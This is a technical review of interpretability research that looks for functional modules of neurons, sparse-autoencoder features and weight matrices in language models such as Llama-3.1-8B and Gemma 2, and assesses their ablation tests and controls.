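By January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research had come to doubt the broader strategy of finding features in activations first and connecting them afterwards. Their post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that studying each layer's activations in isolation may reveal patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. This criticism applies less to the LIB because the LIB also uses gradients. But the researchers doubt that any public technique, in its basic form, handles all of the post's counterexamples.

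One of these counterexamples suggests that switching to SAE latents would not be enough to reveal modules. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and that one later neuron depends only on colour and another only on shape. An SAE will tend to learn one latent for each of the four combinations, because then only one latent is active at a time. Each latent can then have an edge to both neurons, which merges the colour and shape modules that the graph would have if colours and shapes had separate features.

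*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the team's next method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in the same month. The method splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training encourages each component to be simple and each input to need as few components as possible. A component can span several layers, so it can describe a whole mechanism without the need to cluster a graph of features. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy settings, including one with features in superposition, but Braun and colleagues had not yet scaled it to real-world models. They cite the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to training settings as obstacles.

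## Neuron modules in Llama-3.1-8B

Two and a half years after the LIB experiments found no modules in language models, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reported thousands of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper is by Igor Shilov, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues at the AI company Goodfire and Imperial College London. It uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, rather than LIB features or SAE latents. The model has 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons.

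The researchers also had the narrower goal of finding small groups of neurons that account for some of the model's predictions, rather than dividing the whole network cleanly into parts. They measured success by ablation on new prompts instead of by a modularity score.

### Neurons that matter together

Each prompt is a piece of text for which the model predicts the next token. Shilov and colleagues take the token $\hat y$ that the model considers most likely and give each neuron $i$ the score

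$$s_i=\Big|\,a_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_i}\,\Big|$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the log probability of $\hat y$ would change if the neuron were zero. It ignores the sign, so a neuron that works against the prediction can score as high as one that supports it. The gradient shrinks when the model is already nearly certain, but it shrinks for all neurons in roughly the same proportion, so their ranking should change little.

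The researchers keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 neurons per prompt. They leave out the last two layers because the scores there seemed spread over more neurons, even on single prompts.

Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against a known mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the same model works out which month is six months after August by ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. When Shilov and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by average score, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 on addition problems, and 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random would usually include none. The graph contains less information, however, because each prompt contributes only five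 neurons per layer.

To build the graph, the researchers ran 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about half a million from sources such as computer code and quiz questions, chosen to include behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The weight of the edge between two neurons is a z-score. It measures how far the number of prompts on which both made the list, $n_{ij}$, exceeds the number expected from their separate frequencies:

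$$z_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}-n_in_j/N}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of prompts on which neurons $i$ and $j$ made the list, $N$ is the number of prompts and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation expected by chance. An edge needs a z-score of at least 8 and at least 5 shared prompts. If two neurons each make the list on 10,000 prompts, chance gives about 10 shared prompts with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so an edge between them needs at least 36. The minimum count matters for rare neurons, because two neurons that each make the list on 100 prompts would get a z-score above 30 from a single shared prompt.

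With the usual formula for $\sigma_{ij}$, the z-score is $\phi\sqrt N$, the phi coefficient times the square root of the number of prompts. For 10 million prompts, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a phi of 0.0025. The cutoff therefore removes most edges that arise by chance but keeps very weak relations, so the clustering must separate strong relations from weak ones.

These co-attribution edges connect neurons that are important together, even if neither acts on the other. For example, a neuron in layer 5 and another in layer 14 that both promote words like "hour" after "an" get an edge even if changing the first has no effect on the second. Two successive steps of one computation would get the same kind of edge, so the graph can't distinguish a chain of steps from a set of neurons doing the same thing in parallel. A neuron that is strongly active but doesn't affect the prediction gets no co-attribution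 edge, though it could get a co-activity edge.

### Clustering and the three tests

The researchers cluster the graph with the Leiden algorithm and the constant Potts model, which merges two groups only if the average edge weight between them exceeds $\gamma$. They set $\gamma$ in turn to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, which correspond to average associations of roughly 0.01 to 0.3 on the phi scale. Each value gives a separate division of the graph. They pool the modules from all six divisions and keep those with at most 128 neurons.

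They treat 17 "always on" neurons separately, because these neurons appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already excluded 12 constantly active neurons from their analysis of a chat version of the same model. At least three of those 12 are also among the 17.

Each test compares the model's normal prediction $p$ with its prediction $q$ after an intervention, using the KL divergence:

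$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If the intact model is certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%. A module explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

1. **Necessity.** Setting the module's neurons to zero gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
2. **Sufficiency.** Setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
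3. **Layer necessity.** Setting all the neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.

The third test serves as the control for the second.

A module doesn't have to pass in all its layers. The researchers list the layers where it has neurons and try every unbroken run in that list, so a module with neurons in 15 layers gets 120 attempts on each prompt. They intervene only at the last token.

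### How many prompts the modules explain

The tests used 8.9 million new prompts. The share with at least one explanation depends on how many layers a single module has to explain:

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, best single resolution ($\gamma=256$) | 5.7% |
| At least 1 layer, modules of at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
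| At least 8 layers, modules of at most 16 neurons | 2.5% |

The gap between 5.7% and 10.3% shows that no single resolution suits every module. But six values seem to be enough, because a sweep of 14 raised coverage only to 10.4%. Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used to build the graph (10.2%), so the modules aren't specific to those prompts.

"Explained" here covers only what the tested layers' neurons contribute at the last token, not the whole prediction. When a module passes in one layer, the other 31 layers, all the attention blocks and the processing of earlier tokens are still intact. A module that passes in 12 layers still leaves 20 untouched. A 100% pass rate was never attainable, because a prompt can't pass if removing the tested layers barely changes the prediction.

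Each prompt also has many chances to pass. Its 150 top neurons could belong to as many as 900 modules across the six resolutions, and one success on one run of layers is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns about this kind of search. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem here, because the search is repeated on each one.

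A better safeguard is to give meaningless modules the same search. In a smaller run, with a graph built from one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues exchanged neurons between modules within each layer. Every module kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared in as many modules as before. They also repeated the whole procedure with other ways of choosing the top five neurons. These are the results with up to 10,000 modules:

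| Modules built from | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times gradient, neurons then shuffled | 2.91% |
| Activation times size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

The real modules explain more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so the grouping matters. The 2.91% is only partly luck, because the shuffled neurons all come from successful modules, and a single influential neuron can account for a layer's contribution in any group. One neuron should be enough much less often when a module has to pass in several layers at once. The figures for four and 12 layers are probably less inflated for this reason, although the shuffled comparison covers only the one-layer requirement.

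The three activation-only scores did no better than the shuffled modules, which is evidence against using co-activity graphs of neurons to find modules that pass ablation tests. Neurons that are strongly active together often have no common effect on the prediction, as Lange and colleagues found in small digit classifiers. However, ranking by activation also selects different neurons, so the comparison changed the nodes as well as the edges. A next step would be to select neurons by their attribution scores and then connect them by correlation. SAE latents might also do better than neurons in a co-activity graph, since a latent is usually zero and its activity carries more information.

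### From common phrases to multiplication

Most of the modules are small, typically with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. Here are some examples, with the model's top prediction and its probability before and after removing the module:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | Intact | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
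| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5 | "come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Hold back "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |

At $\gamma=256$, 5,281 modules each explained at least ten prompts. Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort these modules by function. Modules for common phrases made up 42% of the total, and modules that suppress particular words another 20%. Grammar modules made up only 3% of the total but accounted for 15% of the explained prompts, because grammatical choices come up often. Modules for retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying and factual recall, made up 4% of the total and accounted for 3% of the explained prompts. The researchers caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

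Most of these functions are much narrower than what people usually call a capability. A module that completes "each other" is a real part of the model's computation, but an analyst would need a very large number of such modules to explain how the model writes a coherent paragraph.

### Six neurons for "an"

The most thoroughly tested module makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Its full version passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To check whether the module also matters on most prompts ending in "an", Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 of them without regard to the test results. They focused on six of the module's neurons, one in each of six layers between 2 and 14.

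| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability of top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability was 0.57 before removal, so a change of 0.42 is large. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model normally predicts "essential", but without the module it predicts "crucial". Removal had little effect on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model apparently support the prediction.

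Keeping only six neurons and four always-on ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, almost preserves the prediction. This is impressive because zero ablation tends to do extra damage. That extra damage also makes the necessity result less certain. The control for necessity was weak too. Removing six random neurons did almost nothing, but most neurons have little effect on any given prompt. Removing six neurons with equally high attribution scores would have been a fairer comparison.

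Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, including those six. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the module passes and tried all 64 combinations of its six neurons, with the other neurons in those layers removed except the always-on ones. The strongest neuron on its own is in layer 14. The table identifies each neuron by its layer:

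| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron, even the strongest, changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace each other.

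This pattern can arise without any neuron responding to the loss of another. If the neurons' contributions simply add up to more than is needed, each neuron looks unnecessary when removed alone. Suppose that the log odds of a vowel word are −4.5 without the module, and that each of six neurons adds 2.5, bringing the log odds to 10.5. Removing two neurons lowers the log odds to 5.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.004. Removing four raises the divergence to 0.47, and removing all six raises it to 4.5.

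The 99.7% figure covers only prompts on which the module is both necessary and sufficient, so it doesn't prove that the module does nothing else. Suppose some of the six neurons also help with another task, along with 50 neurons outside the module. Removing the six would harm that task, but keeping only the six wouldn't preserve it, so those prompts would fail the sufficiency test and be left out of the figure. A direct test of selectivity would remove the six neurons on ordinary prompts that don't end in "an" and measure the damage. Li and Subramani's comparison across tasks could do the same for many modules at once. These modules probably perform separable functions, but that remains unproven until someone runs such tests.

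### A copying module with one critical neuron

Another module copies a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the model predicts with near certainty that "Delta" follows "should check the". With the module removed, it predicts "location" instead. The module has seven neurons in four of the layers from 23 to 27.

The module's seven neurons aren't interchangeable. With the rest of those layers removed as before, keeping all seven gives a mean KL divergence of 0.05, but removing just one of them, in layer 23, raises it to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the right word, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the word's probability had fallen to less than 0.1%.

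The "an" and copying modules pass the same three tests but are organised quite differently inside, which the graph doesn't show. In the copying module, the other six neurons might depend on the critical one or merely add to its effect. Attention is probably involved too, since some attention heads, called induction heads, copy text from earlier in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues didn't test whether the module works with them.

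### Neuron circuits for chosen tasks

The discovery that a few neurons can do so much was not entirely new. Arora and colleagues had studied how the same model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their effect on the difference in score (logit) between the correct and incorrect verb forms, kept the top-ranked ones, and replaced all the others with their mean values. They measured success by faithfulness:

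$$\frac{m(\text{circuit kept})-m(\text{all replaced})}{m(\text{intact model})-m(\text{all replaced})}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference in score. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the preference for the correct verb. Replacing the circuit itself should make the same formula give 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, came close to both values.

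Circuits built from SAE latents were about the same size as those built from neurons, so the extra dictionary brought little advantage on this task. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP block's output vector instead of the neuron activations. Circuits built from the output vector's coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. A likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that the output coordinates lack.

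This sufficiency test replaces neurons in every layer and at every token, which makes it stricter than the one for modules. But it is weaker in that it checks only the preference between two verb forms, while Shilov and colleagues require the whole next-token distribution to stay nearly the same. The module test replaces neurons only in the module's own layers and at the last token, which helps explain why 9 neurons suffice for "is" or "are" after "there" while a full agreement circuit takes about 200.

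Arora and colleagues also measured directed edges between neurons, using gradients in a copy of the model with its nonlinearities frozen. These attribution edges can show that one neuron acts on another. Computing them within a module would be a good way to find out whether its neurons act in sequence or contribute to the output in parallel.

Their best evidence for separate functions comes from the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 of the 257 high-scoring neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Different groups thus caused different errors, an effect that was not tested for Llama's modules. But this evidence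 comes from one prompt, and both the groups and the scaling factor for each group were chosen by hand.

A follow-up by the same team, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping. It counts two neurons as similar only if the same input tokens drive them and they affect the possible outputs in the same way, whereas co-attribution checks only that both neurons matter. Because *ADAG* compares the direction of the effects, it also separates neurons that push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14% when k-means, a standard clustering method, used the same information. Researchers must still choose the task and the number of groups.

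The follow-up also suggests how much an analysis of the last token misses. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may combine them at the last token, in which case the module search can find only the second group.

### Shared neurons and scattered facts

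Leiden puts each neuron in only one module at each resolution, even if several mechanisms share it. Pooling six resolutions helps a little, because the neuron can be grouped with different neurons at each one.

Recent work suggests that this restriction may be less limiting than the usual picture of polysemantic neurons implies. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token, had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the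 author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is the same in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if we consider only the inputs.

However, a neuron with a single effect may still belong to more than one module. The "John" neuron could work with one set of neurons in text about software and another in text about the Bible. The model uses the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. An ablation test that treated these as separate tasks would make the neurons look unselective, even though they perform the same operation in each.

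About 90% of the prompts have no explanation. One reason may be that some computations involve too many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and a module search that stops at 128 neurons could miss a mechanism that large. The search can also miss small mechanisms, for instance if the 10 million prompts contain too few relevant examples or if the clustering splits the neurons up. Shilov and colleagues found that the modules were sensitive to both the data and the resolution, so the 10.3% of prompts explained here isn't an upper limit for the model.

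## Modules of sparse-autoencoder features

Activity alone did not identify modules of neurons well in Llama-3.1-8B, but it might work better for SAE latents. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built modules from co-activity edges between the latents of Gemma 2 2B and used them to change the model's answers to simple questions.

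### Connected components as modules

Each question combines a concept with a relation. The questions cover the capital, currency and main language of ten countries, the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words, and five transformations of eight verbs (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter). The model answers all of them correctly without intervention.

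For each combination, they built a graph from a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt with an SAE of 16,384 latents on every layer. Keep each latent that is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token.
2. Join two latents in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their values over the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9.
3. Remove latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, then remove any latents left without edges.
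4. Treat each connected component as a module. A connected component is a set of nodes linked by paths of edges, with no edges to the rest of the graph.

This procedure doesn't use a modularity score, but maximising $Q$ with a positive resolution parameter $\gamma$ very close to zero gives the same connected components, because merging any two groups joined by an edge then increases $Q$. At the usual $\gamma$ of 1, the two methods agree if every way of cutting a component in two would remove at least as much edge weight as expected by chance between the two parts. Compact groups usually meet this condition, but long chains don't, so maximising $Q$ splits them. Using connected components keeps chains whole, which is an advantage in a graph that runs through all 26 layers of a model.

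The disadvantage is that a single edge can join two modules. Suppose two groups have ten edges each and one edge between them. $Q$ is 0.45 if they are kept separate and 0 if they are merged, but they form one connected component. Latents in the same component can also be uncorrelated. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, so two latents four steps apart can have a correlation of zero. The modules therefore depend heavily on the cutoff of 0.9 and on removing frequent latents that might link unrelated groups.

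### Replacing one country with another

A prompt typically gave two or three components whose removal changed the output much more than removing the others. Deng and colleagues chose among these by hand. For countries, they took the components whose removal changed the answer most meaningfully, while for words and verbs they had to combine several. For countries and words, they then kept only what the components for the same concept or relation had in common across prompts.

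Removing different modules caused different kinds of error. Given a prompt for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its top answer was "Madrid" at 39%, followed by other European capitals, so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the module for capitals, its top answers were "the" at 12% and "China" at 7%.

The main test used new prompts with different wording and no worked examples. The researchers removed the module for the concept or relation in the question and amplified the module for another one. They counted a success if the model gave the answer that matched the amplified module:

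| Module replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For example, when the researchers asked about China's currency and switched to the modules for Nigeria and capitals, the model's top answer was "Abuja", with a probability of 70%. The country tests worked about equally well on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. With verbs, changing only the relation never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense.

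The success rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the amplification strength that gave the most successes on these same tests. For country modules, the best strength was 10% of each latent's highest observed activation, which gave a 96% success rate. At 20%, the rate fell to 54%. The rates also appear to include swaps that don't change the correct answer, such as replacing France with Germany in a question about currency, but these make up only 12 of the 270 country swaps.

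Deng and colleagues also tested selectivity by removing modules from one task and measuring accuracy on all three. When the removed module and the question came from the same task, they left out questions about the removed concept and relation:

| Modules removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

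There is good evidence that the country modules perform separable functions, especially because removing them left performance on other country questions intact. Removing the verb modules impaired all three tasks, so they don't perform separable functions. Deng and colleagues didn't test sufficiency.

### How much comes from the template

The prompts used to build the graphs had a fixed form. The prompt for capitals began with "The capital city of Peru is Lima", continued with similar sentences for South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and ended with "The capital city of China is". The phrase "capital city" appears four times and "China" only once.

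This largely determines which latents are correlated. If two latents fire only on the token "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, however strongly they fire and even if one represents the country and the other the fourth item in a list. A latent that fires on all four occurrences of "capital" has a correlation close to zero with both. The template is therefore enough to put latents for the country and latents for the relation into separate components, even if the model doesn't process them separately. One could test this by rewriting the prompts so that the country appears several times and the relation once, and checking whether the same modules appear.

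The modules change answers to differently worded questions, which the template can't explain. This is good evidence that the latents carry information about the country or relation that later layers use. But it doesn't show that the graph was needed to find these latents. Selecting all rare latents that fire on the country's name, without computing any correlations, might work just as well.

The closest comparison in the paper uses only the latent whose removal had the largest effect. On country facts, this succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. A single latent therefore accounts for most of the success, though the whole module does better. Part of the difference could be because amplifying many latents by a given proportion is a stronger intervention than amplifying one.

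The country modules may also be less complex than their size suggests. Eight of the ten begin in the first layer, and some extend through nearly all the layers, as we would expect if the residual stream were only carrying the country's identity forward. Balcells and colleagues found many such chains in GPT-2 small. The relation modules are mostly in the last quarter to half of the network, so they are less likely to be copies of the input words.

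### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues replace the usual hand grouping of an attribution graph's nodes with clustering, using MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron, they estimate how much every input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the model's top possible outputs. They then compare two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input contributions, $a$, and of their output contributions, $b$. They set negative values to zero and combine the two as a harmonic mean:

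$$s=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean $s$ is high only if both similarities, $a$ and $b$, are high. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but $s$ is 0.18. Arora and colleagues average $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then apply spectral clustering.

On questions about state capitals, this method gave much more even group sizes than k-means. With 16 groups, the standard deviation of group size was 0.34 times the mean, compared with 2.97 times for k-means. The groups were still poorly separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each node's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The k-means scores were −0.06 and 0.02. The score is also somewhat biased towards the method, because both use the same input and output profiles. The groups are better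 seen as a convenient summary of the graph than as parts with clear boundaries.

The researchers then removed each of the 64 groups in turn. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intact model answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Removing a group labelled as producing capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect on their own. On separate prompts about medication, scaling some groups up or down strongly changed how often the model gave unsafe advice.

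The results of these interventions fit the labels, but the main results include no comparison with random groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues also tested the labels by asking a language model to predict each group's contributions from a description. Automatic descriptions worked about as well as an expert's for inputs (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78, respectively) and better for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). This test used hand-made groups, so it supports the automatic descriptions but does not evaluate the automatic grouping.

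### Grouping features with probe prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) provides the controls that *ADAG* lacks. It groups transcoder features from attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B, using rules instead of a clustering algorithm. A language model writes four or five short "probe" prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and Birardi and Paulo record where each feature is most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the name "Texas". A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before "capital" gets the name "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a group.

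For the Dallas question, the rules put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. About 53% of the influence from the input to the output passed through these features, compared with 30% for a published manual grouping of 21 features.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer about a different entity. They suppressed the groups for one state, for example, and amplified those for another. A swap counted as successful if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the intended answer. Each question involves three concepts: the one it names (Dallas), an intermediate one (Texas) and the answer (Austin). The researchers tried all seven combinations of these concepts, and searched for a better amplification strength if a swap failed:

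| Questions about | Swaps | All three concepts | Best fixed combination | Best combination and strength per swap | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.5% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 5.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The paper's headline success rate of 72.8% depends on choosing the combination and strength for each swap after seeing which ones work. Using one combination for all state capitals at the default strength would succeed at most 43.6% of the time. Both figures are far above the random control's rate, which also took the best of several attempts. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups.

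The random features came from outside all the concept groups, which makes them a weak control. Birardi and Paulo therefore added a stronger one, selecting the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. Swaps using these features succeeded only 4.2% of the time for state capitals and 4.4% for books, so influence alone doesn't explain the labelled groups' higher success rate.

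They also compared their groups with the hand-made ones, using Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made groups for 38. Shuffling the labels of the hand-made groups reduced their number to zero, which is good evidence that the choice of which features to group together matters. However, each attempt with the hand-made groups amplified only four features on average, compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

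In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended answer. In those domains, the random features would have scored higher on a test that measured only suppression. This is a reason to give more weight to Deng and colleagues' successful swaps than to the changes in output they measured after removing a module.

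The paper doesn't compare the rules with a clustering algorithm. The features could also form more groups than the four roles the rules allow, since standard methods for choosing the number of clusters suggested between 8 and 13. The groups depend on concepts extracted from a chosen prompt, so the method is better at organising a known behaviour than at finding unknown ones.

### Communities of weight matrices

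*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) looks for modules at a much larger scale. Its nodes are whole weight matrices, seven per layer, in three related language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The paper calls each matrix a module and a group of matrices a community. One matrix contains tens of millions of weights and serves thousands of neurons, so this study can't show whether features form modules.

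The graph links matrices to 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory and planning, by way of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT 3.5 lists the skills that each question requires, which gives the number of questions $S_{ij}$ in set $j$ that need skill $i$. The researchers then prune the model separately for each set, removing the weights that matter least for its questions. The importance $M_{jk}$ of matrix $k$ is the share of its weights that survive, reduced if pruning changes the model's accuracy. The links between skills and matrices, $B_{ik}$, and the edges between matrices, $P_{kl}$, are

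$$B_{ik}=\sum_j S_{ij}M_{jk}, \qquad P_{kl}=\sum_i B_{ik}B_{il}$$

Two matrices have a strong edge between them if both are important for the same skills. The graph is dense because every matrix usually keeps some weights for every set of questions. The researchers therefore thin it, then run the Louvain algorithm 100 times and combine the results.

They also built a graph of skills, linking those that rely on the same matrices. Its communities matched standard categories, such as memory and language, no better than chance, with adjusted Rand indices between about −0.05 and 0.08. The communities of matrices did differ in their mix of skills.

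To test whether these differences matter, the researchers fine-tuned the models on question sets that matched a community's skills, training either the community's matrices, an equal number of random matrices, or all the matrices. Training the community's matrices changed the weights the most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random ones. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

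This is evidence against strong specialisation at the level of weight matrices. But the random matrices were of the same type as the community's and only one or two layers away, so they may have similar functions. A skill spread over several neighbouring layers would then look unspecialised. Training all the matrices also gives the model far more parameters to adjust, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the skills are distributed.

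Groups of features could be specialised even if no matrices were, since Li and Subramani found that sets of single neurons were much more selective than sets of whole heads and blocks.

### Interventions, controls and labels

Several other studies of SAE graphs, like the one of GemmaScope graphs based on partial correlations, rely on labels and structure and do not intervene on the groups. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) judge their graphs partly by whether latents from the same chapter of a biology textbook lie close together. They had selected the latents partly by how strongly they concentrate in particular chapters, so some agreement was already likely.

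| Study | Nodes | Intervention on whole groups | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | SAE latents | Removing and amplifying | Single latents |
| Birardi and Paulo | Transcoder features | Suppressing and amplifying | Random and equally influential features |
| Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* | MLP neurons | Removing and scaling | No random groups in the main results |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Fine-tuning | Random matrices nearby |
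| Winnicki and colleagues | SAE latents | None | None |

Coherent labels are weak evidence by themselves. None of the components Deng and colleagues found for Spain contained latents whose published descriptions mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included latents described as about Scotland. Yet replacing one country module with another succeeded 96% of the time, so selecting latents by their descriptions would have missed modules that worked.

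Birardi and Paulo have the strongest of these results because their groups beat two kinds of matched control, but the two researchers started from concepts in prompts they had chosen. The Llama-3.1-8B study found its modules without choosing a task for each one and compared them with shuffled modules, but the modules were made of neurons, not SAE latents. No study in the table finds modules of SAE latents without choosing concepts or tasks first and also shows that they beat matched controls.
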